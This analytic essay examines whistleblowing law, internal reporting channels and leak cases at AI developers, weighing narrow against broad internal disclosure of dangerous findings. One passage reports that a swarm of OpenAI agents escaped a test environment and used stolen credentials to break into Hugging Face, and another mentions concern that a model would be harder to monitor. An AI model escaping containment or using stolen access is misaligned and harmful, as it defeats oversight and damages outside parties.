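Evidence on employees' actual behaviour comes from internal hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports by employees at more than 1,000 listed American companies. In the 2018 version of the research, an increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over three years, according to an account published by NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline provider that supplied the data.

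Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems and instead reflect managers' efforts to deal with problems early. Some executives had told the researchers that they aimed to receive no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling its staff about the hotline. An AI developer that receives no complaints about how it handles dangerous findings therefore has no reason to assume that its staff are content.

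These results are correlations. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and good management could explain both the extra reports and the smaller settlements. NAVEX Global sells hotlines, so it benefits from the conclusion. The study used real reports, but it measured lawsuits rather than leaks. Even if leaks fell by as much as settlements did, a company could tell only about a quarter more people without raising its risk of a leak.

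Miceli and colleagues recommend giving employees several ways to report, investigating fairly and telling staff what the company did in response, for example through anonymised accounts of past cases. They admit that little controlled research has tested such advice. The advice does suggest one limited use for wider disclosure, because employees are more likely to believe a complaint will work if they know that earlier ones did. An AI developer can tell staff that a complaint delayed a release without describing the exploit that prompted it.

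### From the Right to Warn letter to California's SB 53

In May 2024, OpenAI was criticised for exit agreements that required departing employees not to disparage the company to keep their vested shares. It dropped the requirement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in Berlin reports that Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements. A few weeks after the criticism of OpenAI, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

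California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects certain employees who report a danger from a *catastrophic risk*, even if the developer has broken no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many dangerous findings, such as an exploit for a little-used program, would not qualify.

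This protection applies only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups, such as the one that three OpenAI researchers, dismissed in 2026, allegedly made to an AI safety organisation.

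Early drafts of California's AI safety law gave whistleblower protections to every employee, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final version leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

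Other employees still have some protection under an older California law, which LawAI describes in a separate commentary. It forbids retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or within the company. SB 53 gave developers new legal duties, so employees can now report a developer that conceals a critical safety incident, or a large developer that misleads the public about its safety framework or doesn't follow it, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. An engineer outside the risk team therefore has protection for reporting that the company broke its own safety plan, but much less for reporting a serious danger that the plan allows.

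Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the AI rules. The company must update the employee every month on its response to the report, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. It must also send a quarterly summary to its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The monthly updates should make employees less likely to give up on the company because they hear nothing, though they don't oblige it to fix the problem.

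Lawyers disagree about how well the law protects employees who suffer retaliation. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, says covered employees can sue for damages and legal fees, and that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects long disputes over what employees can recover. This uncertainty could easily discourage employees from reporting.

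Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, expect the law to improve companies' internal procedures if California takes enforcement seriously. Earlier laws did little to improve them. Miceli and colleagues describe a 1990s survey of personnel executives at large American companies, very few of whom said they had created internal channels in response to new state laws. Most companies relied mainly on an open-door policy, which most employees don't consider effective. SB 53 may do better because it requires large developers to provide a channel.

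### Protection in Europe and the federal bill

The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection started in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. The directive covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors and former employees. Under certain conditions it also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities haven't acted on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the directive only protects people who report a breach of the rules, and a dangerous finding may not involve one.

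The main proposal in the US Congress for an equivalent federal law covering AI staff, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee that day. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith, without requiring them to prove that anyone broke the law. It would protect a contractor who reported that outsiders could steal a model, which SB 53 does not.

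### Who has both the knowledge and the right to report

Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who can use these rights, because employees can't report a danger they haven't heard about. Suppose 100 of a developer's 2,500 employees have the risk-related jobs that SB 53 covers. If all 100 learn of a dangerous test result, any of them can take it to the attorney general with the law's protection. If the company restricts the result to twenty people, including only four risk specialists, only those four can report it with that protection. They might also hesitate to use the anonymous channel, since managers would have only a few people to suspect.

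A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do so by keeping risk staff out of its most sensitive compartments, without threatening anyone or breaking its own reporting policy.

However, if a developer told all 2,500 employees, still only 100 would have SB 53's special protection. The other 2,400 would now know about the danger but have weaker protection if they reported it to the authorities. Some of them might raise it internally, and others might go to a reporter. The law therefore gives a developer a better reason to tell all its risk staff than to tell the whole company. Anthropic could apply this by making sure that all its risk staff are among the 200 or more employees who receive its full risk reports.

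### The developers' own policies

Company policies can protect people the law doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, applies to all its personnel, including interns and agents. They can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about conduct at work and the safety or social impact of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI promises not to tolerate retaliation and to involve only people with "a legitimate need to know" in handling a report.

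The last promise protects the person who complains and lets OpenAI hear a concern about a dangerous finding without spreading the finding further. But colleagues may never learn that a complaint succeeded. OpenAI could tell them the outcome later without naming the person or revealing the details.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leadership detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging OpenAI's response to its own advice.

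AI companies have only recently begun to publish their whistleblowing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a questionnaire for AI developers, OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while Anthropic said it had one that was not public. By the time OpenAI revised its policy two months later, Anthropic had taken similar steps, according to The Information. Anthropic's safety policy already let staff report breaches anonymously. One company objected to the pressure to publish and sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) a cease-and-desist letter.

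Employees may not know about or trust a published whistleblowing policy. Miceli and colleagues report a British survey in which nearly all the large companies that replied had a whistleblowing procedure, but fewer than half said they trained managers to handle concerns, and only 23 per cent said they trained the people who might use it. They pass on a recommendation to start with an anonymous survey of staff. An AI developer could ask whether employees know where to report a dangerous finding, whether they expect the company to act on it, and what they would do if it didn't. Repeating the survey after a complaint would show whether the company's response had changed their answers.

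## Leaks and dismissals at AI developers

Few of the known leaks at AI developers involved a secret the company had told all its staff. The clearest exception is a break-in at OpenAI in 2023, which executives announced to employees but not to the public.

### The break-in OpenAI told its staff about

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting that April and informed the board, but decided not to tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported this on 4 July 2024, citing two people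 familiar with the incident.

The news therefore stayed inside the company for almost fifteen months. OpenAI had roughly 400 employees that spring. If all of them knew, they kept the secret for about 500 person-years before two people talked to a reporter. That is a leak rate of about 0.4 per cent per person per year.

That figure is very rough. Many people joined OpenAI during those months and probably heard about the break-in from colleagues, which would lower the rate. Anyone who quietly told a friend at another company would raise it. A bigger problem is that outsiders know about the announcement only because it leaked. OpenAI may have told its staff about other incidents that never leaked, and counting those would lower the rate too.

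The leak seems to have done little harm beyond embarrassing OpenAI. Readers learned that a hacker had got in and roughly what was taken, but they could not use the article to copy OpenAI's technology or repeat the attack. The story was also more newsworthy because OpenAI had told hundreds of employees but not the public. If OpenAI had published a short notice in April 2023, there would have been much less to leak.

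The theft is a reason for narrower access. If the forum had been split by project, the hacker would still have gotten in but would probably have copied less.

### Two accounts of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo reported his dismissal and that of another researcher. Aschenbrenner gave his account of the dismissal on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June.

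Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with a few colleagues and managers. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him another warning. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign.

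The alleged leak was a document about safety and security measures that Aschenbrenner had shown to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that colleagues often shared documents this way. By his account, the confidential part was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the forum break-in before he joined. According to the newspaper, he alluded to the break-in on the podcast, so he had presumably heard about it from colleagues. When a company tells all its staff something at a meeting, people hired later soon learn it too.

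Mowshowitz warned that the podcast gave only one side, though OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but under either one the dismissal is not a good test of need-to-know restrictions, because Aschenbrenner had written the document himself and no access list would have kept it from him. OpenAI could have avoided part of the argument with a clear rule on what staff may show to outside researchers.

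If his account is right, OpenAI also punished him for taking a security problem to the board. Staff who heard about that would have had less reason to raise the next problem internally.

### Years of warnings about security

Other OpenAI staff had raised similar concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which cited five people familiar with the matter. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors like Google and Anthropic than about security.

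They had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. This dangerous finding about the company's own defences eventually reached the press. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had begun to change its approach to security.

Of the cases at AI developers, this one best fits the argument that people take concerns outside the company when nobody inside acts on them. Telling fewer people would have done little to prevent the disclosure, because the employees had noticed the weaknesses themselves. The case supports only limited conclusions, though. Five people spoke to a reporter after about four years, and there is no record of how many others had the same worries and said nothing. We would also be unlikely to hear about staff who raised a security problem that management then fixed.

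### The dismissals of October 2026

The next dispute at OpenAI grew out of a serious accident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published its findings on 26 August, according to a letter to OpenAI from Representative Casar's office (2026).

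On 1 September, The Information reported security concerns about Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. Broadly, the concern was that people would find it harder to monitor what such models were doing. This was a leak about a dangerous finding, or at least about staff concerns that could become one, and nobody outside the company has identified the source.

Eight days later, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) repeated a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation and allowed data from only one week of the agents' activity.

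Three members of OpenAI's safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, also posted on X that month about the dangers of AI. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

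On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relayed reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. In the letter, they denied being The Information's source and said that their contact with outsiders had been part of their jobs. They also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

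Each of the three described a different situation:

- Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, OpenAI executives and board members supported this work, and he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
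- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had acted "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that a spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to TechCrunch, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied that the company had dismissed them for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say which policies they had broken or what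 information they had mishandled.

### What the three were allowed to share

Whether the three leaked anything depends on what OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI had invited METR in from outside, so an employee who answered its questions could have been doing his job or breaking a rule. If OpenAI had limited METR to one week of data, Korbak could have exceeded that limit by helping METR understand the rest. Neither side has said this happened.

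The researchers wrote that internal policies on the Hugging Face incident "were being developed in real time". If that is right, some of the sharing may have happened before anyone had written down what was allowed. OpenAI's description of "clear policies" suggests that the rules were already in place. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and what the researchers sent.

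Narrower access would have made little difference in Korbak's and Balesni's cases, because they needed sensitive information for their work. But Wang, by her own account, kept access to an executive's mailbox after she had stopped needing it. A company that applied need-to-know properly would have ended that access when she asked. She could not have opened the email, which would have protected both her and the executive.

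There is no public evidence that OpenAI told too many or too few people about the concern over Astra, and the number who knew is unknown. Staff could criticise the company in public, and Balesni apparently had support from executives for his work on monitoring, yet someone still talked to The Information. This is weak evidence against the idea that people stop leaking once they are free to object, because the source may have had no such support or may have thought it would achieve nothing.

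Wang thought the dismissals sent staff the message that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Some employees may stop sharing useful information, even with people who are allowed to have it. Others may decide that talking anonymously to a reporter is safer than talking openly to METR, so leaks would replace authorised contact. A short public explanation of which rule each person broke would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI may have had legal reasons not to give one.

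The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules cover the scope of each assessment, a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and how disputes are settled.

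Without rules like these, ordinary cooperation can look like a leak. Working on site also lets an assessor study sensitive material without taking copies away. Some safety researchers were still disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but made the same complaint.

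### The recording device in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, the day before news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days and its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarised a Justice Department press release.

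ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say cameras recorded him about half a dozen times in September near the conference room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, and it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

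The case against Alfozan is unproven, and his motive is unclear. His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that by 3 December, prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke it because they thought he might flee.

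If the allegations are true, need-to-know rules did not stop an engineer outside the permitted group from trying to learn what executives were saying. The rules did make the attempt harder and more visible, because the engineer had to build or buy a device, hide it and come back for it, while someone in the meeting could have remembered the conversation and left no evidence.

He also allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Most companies let all staff see this information so they can book rooms. A developer could easily hide the calendars of its most sensitive meetings, but a determined person could still watch which room the executives entered.

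Broad disclosure probably would not have prevented this, because a company could share every dangerous finding with its engineers and still hold private meetings about money, hiring and unreleased products.

### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

The best-documented theft at an AI developer involved an engineer with ordinary access. Linwei Ding worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. He copied confidential material from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies based in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

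A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage. According to the indictment, he took more than 500 files over about a year from May 2022. He pasted text from Google's documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

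Ding resembles the thieves in the CERT collection, who mostly had authorised access to what they took and often had another job or business lined up. Google could probably have reduced the loss by giving him access to fewer documents, since 500 files is a lot for one engineer to need. Checking what left his laptop would have had a better chance of stopping him. Greater openness would mainly have given him more to copy, since there is no sign that he resented Google for keeping secrets from him.

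The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes another case with Google among the alleged victims. Prosecutors accuse three engineers of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of sending confidential data to Iran, among other places. Like the Ding case, it concerns deliberate theft by people inside the industry and offers little evidence about how staff respond to bad news.

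### Anthropic's accidental exposures

Anthropic accidentally exposed confidential material twice in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website revealed documents about Mythos. A few days later, Anthropic included the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public software package. The code was about half a million lines long. Anthropic said the second exposure resulted from human error and was not a security breach.

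Automatic checks before publication would have helped more than giving fewer people access, because those who ran the website and prepared the software package needed it anyway.

The unauthorised use of Mythos that April was a little different, because outsiders were already using the model with Anthropic's permission. Every partner that gets access adds people and accounts that an intruder can exploit. This is a reason to limit the number of outside users, but again it isn't evidence for or against informing Anthropic's own staff about what the model can do.

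### Using ChatGPT to trace leakers

OpenAI has reportedly used its own AI to look for the sources of news stories. The Information reported in February 2026 that security staff gave the text of an article to a special version of ChatGPT that could search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. ChatGPT then suggested which files or channels contained the leaked information and who had access to them. It was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anybody this way. OpenAI also said that its models had helped it trace the conference-room device to a particular employee.

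Such a tool works best on narrowly shared secrets, because there are fewer suspects. If executives announced a fact at an all-hands meeting, the tool can't narrow down who leaked it, because everybody knew.

Dismissals are the main public record of who leaks. Leakers are harder to identify when many people know the secret, so this record will include too few leaks of widely shared secrets and make broad disclosure look safer than it is.

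The search tool may also discourage employees from discussing safety concerns on Slack, even with a colleague who could help, if they know the company can search all their messages. Some would move the discussion to a private phone, where the company can't see it and accidental leaks are more likely.

### The cases compared

| Case | What got out | Route | How many knew | Would narrower access have stopped it? |
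|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of its technology | Hacking | Unknown | No, but the hacker might have taken less |
| News of the forum break-in, 2024 | That it had happened | Press | Probably several hundred | Possibly |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A planning document, by his account | Outside researchers | Unknown | No, since he wrote it |
| Ding, 2022–23 | More than 500 files | Theft by an employee | Unknown | Partly |
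| Mythos documents, 2026 | Unpublished drafts | Misconfigured website | Unknown | No |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Error in a public release | Unknown | No |
| Mythos access, 2026 | Use of the model | Unauthorised users | Unknown | Possibly, with fewer outside users |
| Astra article, 2026 | Concern about monitoring | Press | Unknown | Unknown |
| Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Undisclosed | Alleged sharing with outsiders | Unknown | Unlikely, since they needed access for their work |
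| Wang, 2026 | Nothing known to have left the company | Access to an executive's email | Unknown | Yes, by removing old access |
| Recording device, 2026 | Nothing known | Alleged bugging by an employee | People at the meetings | No, since he was already excluded |
| Security warnings, 2026 | Staff concerns about weak security | Press | At least five | Unlikely, since staff had noticed the problems |

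The news of the forum break-in is the only clear test of broad internal disclosure. OpenAI told its whole staff about this dangerous finding, though most of them didn't need it for their work. The result gives some support to both sides. Hundreds of people kept the secret for more than a year, but it eventually reached the press, and a smaller group might never have leaked it.

The security warnings and the Astra article bear on the question less directly. In both cases, some employees apparently took the dangers seriously, and the story reached the press. People who felt ignored over the security warnings had a fairly obvious reason to talk. The identity and motive of the Astra article's source are unknown, so it would be a mistake to assume that anger, conscience or secrecy caused that leak.

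The remaining cases are relevant to other decisions. Ding's theft is evidence for monitoring what employees copy, Anthropic's mistakes are evidence for checking what a company publishes, and the disputes over outside researchers show that unclear rules cause trouble. A developer could fix all these problems without changing how many of its staff hear about a dangerous test result.

Counting the rows that favour each policy would be misleading. One leak can produce several rows, as the forum break-in does, and the companies disclose some kinds of incident much more readily than others. OpenAI accounts for eight of the twelve rows, which may reflect how closely reporters cover it more than how loyal its staff are.

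### Findings that never leaked

The most important cases are missing from the public record. If a developer told 2,000 employees about a dangerous finding and none of them leaked it, nobody outside the company would know about the finding.

Before July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to its unredacted risk reports, so the company may have the most useful unpublished evidence on this question. If none of the passages missing from the public versions leaked, this would be a good example of broad disclosure working, at least for a while. Outsiders might not have recognised any that did leak.

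News reports also leave out narrowly held findings that never leaked. Suppose a developer told ten people about each of 100 dangerous findings and 1,000 people about each of another ten, and two findings from each group leaked within a year. The leak rate would be 2 per cent for the narrowly held findings and 20 per cent for the widely shared ones, but a newspaper reader would see two leaks under each policy and might think them equally safe. The leak rate per person told, however, would be ten times lower under broad disclosure.

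A developer could work out both rates by keeping the same records as the organiser of an embargo and also recording which layer each group learned. It could give an outside assessor only the totals. The figures would be most useful for leaks to the press, since they would still miss quiet leaks.
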